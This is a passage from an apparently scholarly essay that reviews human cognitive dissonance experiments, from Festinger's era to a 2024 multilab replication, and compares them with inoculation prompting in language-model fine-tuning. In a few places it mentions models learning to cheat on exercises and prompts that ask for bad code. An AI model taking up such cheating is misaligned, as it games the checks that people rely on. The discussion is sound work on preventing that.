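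A third of the students gave their name and home town on video and agreed not to tell anyone their real opinion until the end of the semester. Another third made the same kind of video and a second one explaining why they had made the first. The rest made an anonymous audio recording. The averages below are derived from the published test statistics and the researchers' remark that the highest group finished four points above neutral. The scale ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 30 (strongly agree).

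| Recording | 50 cents | $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Video with name, no explanation allowed | 19 | 8 |
| Video with name, followed by an explanation | 12 | 5 |
| Anonymous sound recording | 7 | 10 |

The gap in the first row is very large, since more than 95 per cent of the students in the original survey had answered 0, 1 or 2. Refusals can't explain it. Three students in the low-paid group of that row refused to make the recording and none in the high-paid group did, but if those three had taken part and still answered 1, the low-paid group's average would have been about 15.

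The evidence for the reverse pattern is much weaker. The abstract reports that more money produced more change in the anonymous condition, but the difference of three or four points was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that low pay lost its advantage when nobody could connect the speaker with his words. Rosenberg's explanation does not easily account for this, because the students had the same arguments to present in all three conditions.

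Letting students take back what they had said made less difference than the researchers expected. The effect of payment was smaller in the second row than in the first, but not reliably. Festinger had limited his argument to statements that people can't withdraw, yet low pay still changed the opinions of students who withdrew theirs more than high pay did. These students may still have felt that they had temporarily deceived the class.

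Helmreich and Collins also mention five earlier attempts to get the low-pay effect from essays that students wrote publicly, all of which failed. Essays still became a standard task later, and the large replication published in 2024 used them.

### What happens to the listener

If the effect comes from misleading someone, it should depend on whether the listener believes the lie. Joel Cooper and Stephen Worchel tested this in 1970 by varying whether the listener seemed convinced. A follow-up, *Mistreatment of an esteemed other as a consequence affecting dissonance reduction*, also varied whether the speaker liked the listener. The researchers reasoned that convincing someone of a falsehood is unpleasant only if one likes that person, and speakers changed their attitudes only when they had convinced a listener they liked. Speakers contradicted themselves just as much when they disliked the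 listener, so contradiction alone could not have produced the change.

*Attitude Change and Attitude Attribution* (Calder, Ross and Insko, 1973) reports one experiment that varied payment, choice and consequences. In it, 108 women told someone waiting to take part that a dull task was interesting. In some conditions, believing this had bad consequences for the listener.

| | Free to refuse | Required to lie |
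|---|---|---|
| Listener harmed | Lower pay produced more change | Higher pay produced more change |
| Listener not harmed | Neither pattern | Neither pattern |

In 1972, Barry Collins and Michael Hoyt had proposed a rule that fits much of this. People change their attitudes after arguing against them only if they feel responsible for a bad result. Both an order and a large payment make someone feel less responsible, and if nobody is worse off, there is no bad result to feel responsible for. The rule does not obviously explain the top right cell, where the women had no choice and more money increased their attitude change.

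Schlenker and colleagues explained that cell by treating the money as a possible bribe. They cited a 1971 study by Duane Kauffmann in which observers were more likely to see a payment as a bribe when the recipient had little freedom to refuse. A moderate payment can excuse what someone did, but one that looks improper makes it worse. On this account, responsibility would be high for very small payments, lower for reasonable ones, and high again for suspiciously large ones.

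They tested this by having 64 students each record a video speech against wearing seat belts, supposedly to be shown to schoolchildren. Each student received 50 cents or $2.50. After they had been paid, the experimenter told some students that observers behind a one-way mirror were studying how people's behaviour relates to their opinions, and told others that the observers were studying how behaviour relates to moral values. There were actually no observers. The students then rated how far they agreed that people should not wear seat belts, on a 13-point scale.

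| Supposed interest of the observers | 50 cents | $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Moral values | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Sixteen students who made no speech averaged 3.4. The low-pay effect in the top row was statistically significant and the reverse effect in the bottom row was not, but the two patterns differed significantly from each other (p < 0.02). Incentive theory can't explain that difference, because the students had finished arguing before the experimenter mentioned opinions or morals.

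Schlenker and colleagues suspected that the students were defending their reputations. Rosenberg had assumed that someone who wants to look incorruptible will stick to his old opinion. But the experimenter usually doesn't know the old opinion, so a student who says he strongly favours seat belts effectively admits that he spoke against them for the money. It is safer for him to say that he never felt strongly about them. If so, the attitude ratings in these experiments may reflect the students' excuses rather than a change in what they believed.

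### A pill that explains the tension

None of the experiments so far measured discomfort. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, tested for it indirectly by giving people something else to blame it on. Seventy-seven first-year college men took a pill in what they thought was a separate experiment, then wrote an essay against their own opinion, with either high or low choice about writing it. The essay supported a ban on inflammatory speakers, according to a video lesson by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. The experimenters told some of the men that the pill would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and the rest that it had no side effects.

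Among students who expected no side effects, those who had chosen to write the essay changed their attitudes more, as usual, and felt more tense. Choice made almost no difference to the attitudes of students who thought the pill would make them tense. It made more difference than usual among those who expected the pill to relax them, presumably because feeling tense anyway suggested that something was really wrong.

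This is hard to reconcile with Bem's theory. If a student infers his opinion from what he wrote and whether he was free to refuse, a pill's supposed side effects should make no difference. Discounting could still be involved, but the student would be explaining a feeling instead of an act. The pill would be enough to explain his tension, so he would give less weight to the essay as its cause and have less reason to revise his opinion.

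In a 1978 study that Croyle and Cooper summarise, Joel Cooper, Mark Zanna and Peter Taves gave students real drugs but told them all that the drugs were placebos. Among students with high choice, an amphetamine increased attitude change and a sedative reduced it. Even students with little choice changed their attitudes after taking the amphetamine. They had no reason to blame the drug for how they felt and could blame the essay instead.

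Croyle and Cooper then looked for the tension itself in a second experiment on the alcohol ban. They counted brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance, which become more frequent when people are aroused. Students who chose to write against their own opinion averaged 8.1 rises after adjustment, compared with 5.5 for those who were required to do so and 4.6 for those who chose to write what they believed.

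However, the students with the most arousal did not change their attitudes. Croyle and Cooper thought these students had blamed the recording equipment for their tension, as others had blamed the pill. The researchers had anticipated this problem, so they first tested the essay without the equipment. The evidence still has a gap, because the arousal appeared in one group of students and the attitude change in another.

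### Dividing the cases between the theories

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that dissonance theory and self-perception theory were each right about different cases. People usually find a range of positions acceptable, not only the one they hold. Someone who favours a small tax rise might accept a slightly larger one but reject a doubling. If he argues for a position he finds acceptable, he has no serious conflict and infers his attitude from what he did, as Bem said, but if he argues for one he rejects, he feels dissonance.

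To test this, the researchers gave some participants an outside explanation for any tension they felt. Those who had endorsed a position they rejected changed their attitudes no more than people given little choice, so the outside explanation removed the effect. Those who had endorsed an acceptable position still changed theirs, which suggests that tension played no part. David Ronis and Anthony Greenwald disputed the division in 1979, and the original researchers replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain all the results.

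The division doesn't settle which theory explains the 1959 result. A student who felt neutral about the spools and pegs might have accepted "quite pleasant" as a description but rejected "exciting", and Festinger and Carlsmith didn't measure which descriptions students would accept.

In 1984, Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed a revision of dissonance theory that became known as the New Look. They argued that dissonance comes from feeling personally responsible for something unwanted, and that contradicting a belief is just one way this can happen. Scher and Cooper later tested this in *Motivational Basis of Dissonance* by having people write essays for or against their own views. Writers who felt responsible for a bad consequence showed dissonance even when they had written what they believed.

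Others thought the revision neglected people's self-image. *Taking a Closer Look* defends the psychologist Elliot Aronson's older proposal that dissonance arises when people violate an important part of their view of themselves. On this account, harming a listener matters because it conflicts with seeing oneself as a decent person. That would explain many of the same results, with self-image as part of the cause.

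Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues went further in *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary* by removing the consequences. In their first experiment, people tasted a pleasant or unpleasant drink, wrote a sentence saying they liked it, and threw the paper away. Nobody else could be misled, but the researchers still reported dissonance. Their result and Scher and Cooper's are compatible if either a contradiction or a harmful consequence can cause dissonance. In that case, the 1984 revision identified one cause but wrongly treated it as the only one.

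### The conditions by 1984

By 1984, researchers who accepted the low-pay effect generally thought it depended on the conditions below. The right-hand column compares these conditions with supervised fine-tuning on finished responses, based on inference from how that method works.

| Condition for the human effect | In supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The person argues for something that he rejects | The response may be one that the model would rarely produce, but nobody has to establish what it believes |
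| He feels free to refuse and already knows the payment | The model has no opportunity to refuse |
| The payment is enough to get him to agree, but too small to excuse him and not so large that it looks like a bribe | The instruction is either in the prompt or missing from it |
| He feels responsible for a bad result that he could have foreseen, such as misleading someone he likes | The training response reaches no listener |
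| He feels tense and has nothing else to blame for it | The method does not depend on any feeling of tension |

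## 1963–2018: whether an excused act changes later honesty and self-image

In the experiments on payment and choice, psychologists asked people about one task or one issue, usually within minutes of the lie. The closest human equivalent to testing generalization in a model would be to have someone act for a strong or weak outside reason, then later see whether they do something similar, unprompted, in a different setting. A few psychologists ran experiments like this from the 1960s on, mostly with children, and the first act was usually a good one.

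### The forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, used threats to stop children from playing with a toy they wanted. According to dissonance theory, a child who wants a toy but leaves it alone has a conflict to resolve. A severe threat explains why he left it alone. A mild threat may also stop him, but it explains less, so he may decide that the toy wasn't much good.

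The children were 11 girls and 11 boys at the Harvard Preschool, all about four years old. The experimenter had spent several weeks playing with them, so they knew him well. He showed each child five toys, including a battery-powered tank and a set of dishes, and ranked the child's preferences by holding up two toys at a time and asking which one the child would rather play with. He put the child's second choice on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes.

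The mild threat was that he would be annoyed if the child played with the toy. The severe threat was that he would be very angry, take all his toys home and never come back, and think the child was "just a baby". He watched through a one-way mirror. One or two children touched the toy, but none played with it under either threat. When he came back, he let the children play briefly with all five toys and then asked them to rank the toys again.

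Every child did both versions, about 45 days apart, half of them in each order. Several weeks later, half the children did a third version, in which the experimenter made no threat and took the toy with him when he left. Here is how many children moved the toy up or down their ranking.

| | Moved up | No change | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (the same 22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
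| Toy removed, no threat (11 of them) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

In both of the bottom two rows, 64 per cent of the children liked the toy more afterwards and none liked it less. Aronson and Carlsmith suggested that this was because the experimenter had drawn attention to the toy, or because the children had grown tired of the other four. Children who resisted the toy under a severe threat liked it about as much afterwards as children who had no chance to play with it. Resisting the toy lowered its appeal only when the threat was mild.

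The third version isn't a perfect baseline, because the children had already been through the other two and a toy the man took on his errand may have seemed especially valuable. But the comparison between the two threats doesn't depend on this baseline, and the difference between their effects was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.003).

Because every child obeyed, the two threats produced the same conduct, which avoids the problem that Festinger and Carlsmith saw in Kelman's experiment. It also means that leaving the toy alone was no evidence of disliking it, just as agreeing to lie for a dollar was almost no evidence of liking the work. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* offers a self-perception explanation, in which the children were a bit unsure how much they liked the toy and inferred it from what they had done. But they had ranked it second out of five shortly before. Still,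 Aronson and Carlsmith had to drop three other children for inconsistent choices, so four-year-olds' preferences may be unstable enough for Bem's theory to apply.

The second session also began with a ranking, which showed whether the first threat still had an effect after 45 days. Of the 11 children who had received the mild threat first, five now ranked the toy lower and one ranked it higher. Of the 11 who had received the severe threat first, two ranked it lower and three higher. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to be reliable with so few children. Aronson and Carlsmith thought it would be ambitious to expect one mild threat to produce a lasting dislike.

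### The same toy, weeks later

Jonathan Freedman measured children's behavior rather than their rankings of toys. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), he told children not to play with a very desirable toy, again using either a strong or a weak threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, the children who had resisted got another chance to play with the toy, without the threat. About a third of those from the weak-threat group played with it, compared with at least two thirds of those from the strong-threat group.

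This might only show that children remember the two threats differently. A child who was afraid of an angry man can forget the ban once the man has gone, while a child who heard a mild request may think it still applies. Freedman's comparison groups help check this explanation. They heard the same threats, but the experimenter stayed in the room, so the children never had to resist the toy on their own. In those groups, the severity of the threat made little difference weeks later. The lasting effect seems to have required both a mild threat and time alone with the tempting toy.

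Freedman's result resembles a change in a model's behaviour more than a ranking does, but the children were still deciding about the same toy. They may have learned only that this toy was dull or off limits. Similarly, a model that stopped cheating on only one exercise would not have generalized.

Aronson and Carlsmith hoped for a broader effect, suggesting that parents who responded to aggression with mild threats might lead their children to value aggression itself less. They cited surveys in which parents who punished aggression more severely had more aggressive children. That correlation is weak support, since aggressive children may provoke harsher punishment.

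### From a toy to cheating in a game

In 1973, Mark Lepper tested whether the severity of a threat used to stop children from playing with a toy affected their later honesty. He had second-grade children resist an attractive toy under a mild or a severe threat. About three weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated session with a different adult, they played a game in which they could win prizes only by reporting a false score. The children who had received the mild threat cheated less than those who had received the severe one.

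Of the human studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether a trait generalizes. The game had nothing to do with the toy, so disliking the toy could not have made a child more honest about his score. Lepper used Bem's theory to explain the result. A child who leaves a toy alone with little reason to can conclude that he is a good child who resists temptation, and he still sees himself that way when he plays the game, whereas a child who has faced a severe threat concludes only that he did not want to get into trouble.

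This makes it harder to explain the earlier results with the same process. A child who decides that the toy is dull doesn't think he has resisted anything, so his restraint gives him little reason to think he is good. To see himself as good for leaving the toy alone, he has to remember that he wanted it. Some children may have changed their view of the toy and others their view of themselves, or the same child may have done a little of both.

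The first act in Lepper's experiment was also good, and the strong outside reason kept that good behaviour from spreading. Inoculation prompting is meant to keep bad behaviour from spreading in the same way. If a single process explains both, it should work whether the act is good or bad, and ordering children or models to behave well should be a poor way to teach them good behaviour.

But people may resist concluding from a lie that they are liars, even though most are happy to conclude from a good act that they are good. So Lepper's result is not enough to predict the reverse, that a child who lies for a small reward will cheat more three weeks later.

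A threat can also affect honesty more directly. *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) describes an experiment in which 372 children aged four to eight had to say whether they had broken a rule. The experimenter told some of them that telling the truth would make her happy, and others that it would make them happy with themselves. The second appeal worked better when the children did not expect punishment. This could mean that a strong outside reason weakened the appeal to the children's own standards. A simpler explanation is that children who expect punishment have more reason to lie. The experiment measured only immediate honesty, so it doesn't show how a threat affects children later.

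### Paying children to draw

The drawing experiment that Lepper published with David Greene and Richard Nisbett in 1973 shows the same pattern for interest. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to get a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others drew and received the same certificate as a surprise afterward, and a third group drew without any award. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during ordinary playtime and watched the children.

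The children who had drawn for the certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who got no award and 18 per cent for those who got one as a surprise. Receiving an award therefore did not by itself reduce the children's interest in drawing. A surprise award can't have been their reason for drawing, which fits Linder and colleagues' finding that payment can justify a decision only if people know about it beforehand.

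Psychologists have argued for decades about how far this result extends. In 1994, Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce combined the results of about a hundred experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce interest. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan disputed their methods and in 1999 published an analysis of 128 experiments, in which prizes and money reduced how much people later chose to do the activity, while praise increased it. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 with a larger collection of experiments. They found that rewards reduced interest mainly when people already liked the task and expected a prize that did not depend on how well they did it, and that rewards could increase interest in dull tasks.

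The disagreement matters for teachers and employers, but it barely affects the nursery-school result. Those children liked drawing and had been promised a certificate just for doing it, and both sides find that people lose interest under those conditions.

The implication for inoculation prompting is less clear. The certificate reduced an interest the children already had, while an inoculation prompt is supposed to stop a new tendency from forming in a model that had little of it before. The dull tasks are arguably a better comparison, and rewards sometimes increased interest in those.

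### Thinking of oneself as honest

On Aronson's account of dissonance, lying troubled the students in 1959 because they thought of themselves as honest, and the contradiction between what they said and what they believed would not have been enough by itself. A student who already thinks of himself as a liar should therefore not be troubled by another lie. A good excuse, such as twenty dollars or an order, would let an honest student lie and still think well of himself.

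According to *Motivated explanation*, a review of how people's wishes affect their reasoning, people who have acted against their own standards do not adjust their attitudes if another boost to their self-esteem is readily available. This supports Aronson. If the contradiction itself were the problem, an unrelated boost should not help, because the contradiction would still be there.

Aronson's view and Bem's theory predict different things about later honesty, although the experiments on opinions could not show this. Suppose two students tell the same lie, one for a dollar and one for twenty. If Aronson is right, both go on thinking of themselves as honest, the well-paid student because he has an excuse and the badly paid student because he has persuaded himself that the work was fun. Neither has any reason to lie more next time. If Bem is right, the badly paid student may instead conclude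 that he is someone who lies for a dollar. Only Bem's theory predicts the human equivalent of the result in models.

In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) developed the idea of an honest self-image into a theory of everyday cheating. In the standard economic account, people cheat whenever the expected gain outweighs the risk and consequences of getting caught. Mazar and colleagues added that people also hold back to avoid thinking less of themselves. They proposed that people can cheat a little without thinking less of themselves, and that they stop at about the point where they could no longer avoid seeing themselves as dishonest.

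They described two things that determine where this point lies. One is how easily a person can describe the act as something else. Taking a friend's ten-cent pencil is easier than taking ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one, because friends borrow pencils. The other is whether the person is thinking about moral standards at the time, because otherwise he does not compare his conduct with them.

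Mazar and colleagues did not apply the theory to orders, but an order seems to be an excellent way to describe a lie as something else, such as doing one's job. If so, an order would protect the liar's self-image and let him lie more than he otherwise would while the order lasts.

Their first experiment tested the effect of thinking about moral standards. They asked 229 students to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. The students then had four minutes to find the two numbers that added up to ten in each of 20 grids. Two randomly chosen students would receive ten dollars for each grid they had solved. Some students left their work for the experimenter to check. Others took their work with them and reported their own scores, so they could claim any score. These are the average scores:

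| | Experimenter checked the work | Students reported their own score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten books | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Ten Commandments | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Students who could cheat and had first listed books claimed to have solved about one more grid than they probably had. Those who had instead tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed no more than students whose work the experimenter checked. They remembered only 4.3 commandments on average, but Mazar and colleagues had expected the reminder to work regardless of how many commandments a person knew.

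In 2018, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a much larger test, in which 25 laboratories followed the same plan, fixed in advance, with 5,786 participants in total. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of the laboratories, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 grids *more* after the Ten Commandments than after the books. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, far from the reduction of 1.4 grids in the original experiment. Recalling the commandments does not seem to make people more honest in this task.

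The failed replication removes the evidence for one part of the theory. It bears less on the claim that people cheat only as much as they can excuse. The evidence for that claim in the first experiment was that students cheated little. Mazar and colleagues calculated that they took only 6.7 per cent of what they could have claimed. But an average of one extra grid could also mean that about one student in fifteen claimed all 20 and the rest were honest. And students who did cheat a little may have worried that nobody would believe a higher score.

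The experiment did not measure how honest the students thought they were, and asking them can itself affect the result. *When Lying Feels the Right Thing to Do*, a study of false insurance claims, left the question out because it might have prompted people to be more or less honest. It measured mood instead. Cheating did not affect mood, and the paper suggests that people had managed to justify what they did. They may have, but cheating could also have left their mood unchanged because they saw nothing wrong with making a false claim in an experiment.

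### Labels and permission

If people act on their view of themselves, telling them what they are like should be able to change their conduct. Robert Kraut tested this in 1973 with people who had just been asked to give to charity. Some of the donors were told that they were charitable, and some of the people who gave nothing were told that they were uncharitable. When a second charity later asked for money, the labelled donors gave more than other donors, and the people labelled uncharitable gave less than others who had refused.

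The second result matters for lying because people given an unflattering label behaved more as it described, rather than rejecting it or giving more to prove it wrong. People therefore do not always manage to protect a good opinion of themselves.

In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen compared labels with ordinary advice as ways to teach fifth graders not to drop litter and to clean up after others. Adults repeatedly told one group of children that they were neat and tidy, and another that they should be. A third group heard neither. The children told that they were tidy changed their behaviour considerably more than those told that they should be. In a second study, telling second graders that they were good at mathematics, or that they worked hard at it, also had more effect than urging them to be good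 at it.

The researchers suggested that advice often fails because it implies a criticism. Telling a child that he ought to be tidy suggests that he isn't. An experimenter who asks a student to lie just this once, as a favour, may similarly imply that the student does not normally lie, although nobody in these studies tested this.

By this reasoning, a label such as "you are a liar" attributes a lie to the person and should make later lying more likely. Permission or an order to tell the same lie attributes it to the situation, so by the discounting principle it should make later lying less likely. The distinction also matters for inoculation prompts, because a prompt that calls a model evil is worded as a label, while one that asks for a particular piece of bad code is worded as permission.

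The evidence for the half about labels is reasonably direct, but there is almost none for the half about permission. The children in Lepper's study obeyed an order to leave a toy alone, and any cheating in the game was their own idea. Mazar and colleagues' students also cheated unasked. Festinger and Carlsmith's students and Maslach's lied on request, but nobody measured how honest they were later.

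Lepper's game could fill the gap. An experimenter could order some people to tell a lie and persuade others to tell the same lie for a dollar, then have both groups play the game a few weeks later, reporting their own scores for a prize. Those who lied for a dollar should cheat more if Bem is right, and the two groups should cheat about equally if Aronson is right.

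## 2024–2026: the experiment repeated on people and on a language model

The experiments on choice from the 1960s to the 1980s suggested that people who are ordered to argue against their own opinion mostly keep that opinion. This seems to be the human finding closest to inoculation prompting, but the groups were small. Croyle and Cooper's first experiment on the Princeton alcohol ban had ten students in each group.

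Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

Vaidis and colleagues expected a smaller effect than the one from 1983. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. They calculated a d of 2.40 for the 1983 experiment, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.40 to 3.37. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had given 0.81 (Kenworthy and colleagues, 2011) and 0.51 (Kim and colleagues, 2014) for induced compliance in general. To be safe, they planned for a choice effect of only 0.20,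 calculated that they needed at least 1,760 people, and recruited nearly three times that number.

### Arguing for higher fees

Some universities already banned alcohol, so an alcohol ban would not work as a topic everywhere. The researchers tested 15 possible policies on students and chose a rise in tuition fees. The two exceptions were the laboratories in Bergen, where students argued for harder exams, and at Shahid Beheshti University in Iran, where they argued for classes at six in the morning.

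At 37 of the laboratories, students answered questions about student life at least a week before the main session, including one that asked them to rate the policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). In the main session, students read that a university committee was considering a substantial fee increase. The committee supposedly had enough arguments against it and now needed arguments in favour to help it decide. Students therefore had reason to think that a good essay might cost them money. This matters because, on Cooper and Fazio's 1984 account, people change their attitudes only when they feel responsible for something unwanted.

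Each student called the experimenter over before starting to write. What happened next depended on the group.

| Group | Essay | What the experimenter did |
|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | Arguments for the fee rise | Said that taking part was "completely voluntary", asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a consent form to sign |
| Told to write | Arguments for the fee rise | Told the student to begin |
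| Neutral essay | Other policies that future committees should look at | The same as for the first group |

The form stated that students would get their payment or course credit whether or not they wrote anything, and let them refuse to release their arguments to the committee. Those who wrote had three to five minutes. They then rated the policy again and said how free they had felt to decline.

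The neutral essay improved on the 1983 design, in which the comparison group argued for what they already believed. Arguing for an existing belief can strengthen it and so exaggerate the gap between the groups. The experimenters knew whether they were offering a choice, but not which essay a student in the two free-choice groups had to write, so they could not influence the comparison between those two groups.

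### No difference between choice and orders

The researchers had 3,822 people left after excluding one laboratory that had lost more than half its participants, along with students who had guessed the study's purpose, would not be at the same university the next year, or had been disturbed during the session. These are the group averages.

| | Free to refuse | Told to write | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
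| How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Attitude before | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Attitude after | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, for students who answered both times | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

The experimenter's words clearly affected how free students felt, with a difference of 2.06 points between the two groups who argued for the fee rise (d = 0.77, interval 0.69 to 0.84). But these groups changed their attitudes by almost the same amount (d = 0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.11), and their final attitudes did not differ either (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04).

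The choice effect was 0.03 points, and the data are compatible with effects from about −0.13 to 0.19. The gap in the 1983 experiment was 4.7 points on a 31-point scale, equivalent to about 1.25 points on the new study's scale. Even the top of the new range is less than a sixth of the 1983 gap.

The essay itself did have an effect. Students who freely argued for the fee rise changed their opinions more than students who freely wrote about other policies (d = 0.31, interval 0.22 to 0.41). Both groups could refuse, so this comparison isolates the effect of the essay. The planned tests did not compare students told to argue for the rise with the neutral group, but the table shows a gap of the same size (0.97 against 0.47). That gap would be ambiguous by itself because the two groups differed in both essay and choice. Together with the other two comparisons, it suggests that arguing for the fee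 rise changed students' opinions whether or not they had a choice.

The average student's strong opposition weakened only slightly, and about half of that change also appeared in the group that wrote about something else. Perhaps hearing that a committee was seriously considering an increase made the idea seem less outrageous.

The researchers checked whether their choices in the analysis affected the results. Averaging four questions about the policy gave the same result as using one, and the effects did not vary reliably between laboratories. The researchers also repeated the analysis without students who had refused to write or had ignored the instructions, as earlier researchers usually did. This removed 11 per cent of the students who were free to refuse and 6 per cent of those told to write, an imbalance that carries the same risk as the uneven exclusions in 1959. Removing these students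 made little difference, and the choice effect on attitude change was still only 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14).

### Discomfort without a choice

Vaidis and colleagues also asked students to rate how uncomfortable and how conflicted they had felt while writing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Students who argued for the fee rise felt more conflicted (averaging 2.61 if they could refuse and 2.66 if they had been told to write) than those who wrote the neutral essay (1.89). They also felt slightly more uncomfortable, and again having a choice made no difference.

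Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science that the effect of writing the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. Festinger's original version was about contradiction, and choice became essential only in later versions. Writing against one's opinion produced both discomfort and attitude change, as Festinger would have predicted.

But the discomfort does not seem to have caused the change. Among students who freely argued for the fee rise, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted ended up less favourable to it. Students who hated the idea may have both disliked writing the essay and been hard to persuade. Or students who had already changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort. The researchers had not designed the study to separate these possibilities, and they were cautious about what the ratings meant.

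A simpler explanation is that students persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise, a process Janis and King had proposed in the 1950s. This explanation does not require discomfort or give choice a special role. It also makes the human result look unlike inoculation prompting, where the stated reason makes the difference. In the fee experiment, what students wrote affected their opinions, but the reason for writing it did not.

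The largest test of induced compliance therefore gives no sign that lack of choice protects people's beliefs. The experiment did not test whether payment protects them, because it did not vary payment for the essay. It also could have missed an effect that depends on deceiving someone, because no participant lied to a listener. In 1966, Carlsmith, Collins and Helmreich found that low pay changed opinions more than high pay after a face-to-face lie, but not after an anonymous essay. Festinger and Carlsmith's result comparing payments of one dollar and twenty dollars still needs its own large replication.

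### Did the students feel forced?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the students who were told to write did not really feel forced. Their average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so many may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, compared the figure with earlier experiments and agreed that it was high. However, nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings for their low-choice groups, and the researchers had still taken the results as support for dissonance theory.

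Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) raised a similar objection in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*. They reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had said. Students who argued for the unpopular policy moved towards it only if they reported a lot of freedom. Pauer and colleagues concluded that the feeling of choice is crucial after all, but that experimenters' instructions may no longer be a good way to create that feeling. Modern consent forms, for example, tell everyone in a study that taking part is voluntary.

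This is a reasonable point about laboratories, but the correlation has other explanations. Sleegers and colleagues suggested that students with strong opinions may both resist changing them and feel less free when they have to write the opposite. People who generally feel in control of their lives may also be more relaxed about changing their minds. And if feeling free makes people change their attitudes to match what they wrote, it is unclear why students in the neutral group who felt freer changed less. Students also rated their freedom after they had given their attitudes, so those who had become more favourable to the fee rise may have remembered the essay as more voluntary.

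Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids most of these problems. Being offered a choice raised felt freedom by 2.06 points and attitude change by 0.03, or about 0.015 points of attitude change per point of freedom. The top of the confidence interval gives about 0.1. This calculation assumes that each extra point of freedom matters about equally. An effect could be harder to see if people are protected from attitude change only when they feel almost no freedom. But ratings in the group told to write varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.78), so a good number of those students must have felt little freedom, more than in the group that could refuse. Some difference in attitude change should therefore still have appeared, unless the effect is small.

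Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that the essays were too long, that an unrelated task at the start had distracted students, and that students had blamed their tension on the pandemic, as participants in Zanna and Cooper's experiment blamed the pill. Sleegers and colleagues replied that blaming the pandemic should also have removed the effect of the essay, but that effect remained. They added that if a short task beforehand can prevent the choice effect, the effect can hardly occur in ordinary life, where people have nearly always just been doing something else.

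They agreed that one failed replication does not refute dissonance theory, which also draws on other kinds of experiment. But they objected that when attitudes do not change, a defender can always propose that people blamed their discomfort on something else or decided that the issue was unimportant. Unless researchers specify in advance when people will react in these ways, no result can count against the theory.

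### Why so many earlier studies found the effect

The null result carries more weight because the earlier experiments were less careful. Sleegers and colleagues found 104 published studies that varied how much choice people had about writing an essay against their own opinions. The average study had about 17 people in each group, and half had 13 or 14 at most. None was preregistered, and two had public data. A study needs 86 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology (d = 0.43), and the largest of the 104 had 70.

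Small studies can make an effect look large. With 17 people in each of two groups, the standard test gives a significant result only when the observed d is at least about 0.7. If the true effect is 0.2, most studies of this size will find nothing significant, and any that find a significant effect in the expected direction will overestimate it more than threefold. If significant results are easier to publish, the published average can be high even when the true effect is small or absent.

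That could explain the meta-analytic averages of 0.51 and 0.81, though it does not prove them wrong. Those averages cover induced compliance in general, including experiments that differ from the one on fees. For the effect of choice on essay writers, the large replication is much better evidence than the average of many small studies.

*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* adds evidence from outside the laboratory, drawing on research into military conscription, fraternity hazing, and religious groups whose prophecies failed. Coerced or effortful participation did not generally lead people to justify what they had gone through. Hazing did not predict greater solidarity, and groups did not tend to survive a failed prophecy.

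Some of this evidence is less damaging to dissonance theory than it first seems. Conscripts have a strong external reason to serve, so the theory would not predict that they come to approve of the army. The hazing result is harder for the theory to explain, because students choose to join a fraternity and should want to justify an unpleasant initiation. But hazing involves effort rather than arguing for a position one rejects, and members who disliked it may have left.

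The replication data may still show an effect in some groups. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* proposes reanalysing the data from 18 countries, and predicts that the effect of acting freely will be stronger among people who see themselves as independent of others and in more individualistic countries. Results varied little between laboratories, so there is little reason to expect large national differences, but comparing individuals could still reveal a difference.

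### GPT-4o's view of Vladimir Putin

In January 2025, about a year after the replication appeared, *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran et al., 2025) reported that a language model did show the choice effect. The researchers, who included Mahzarin Banaji of Harvard and Eddie Harmon-Jones, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him.

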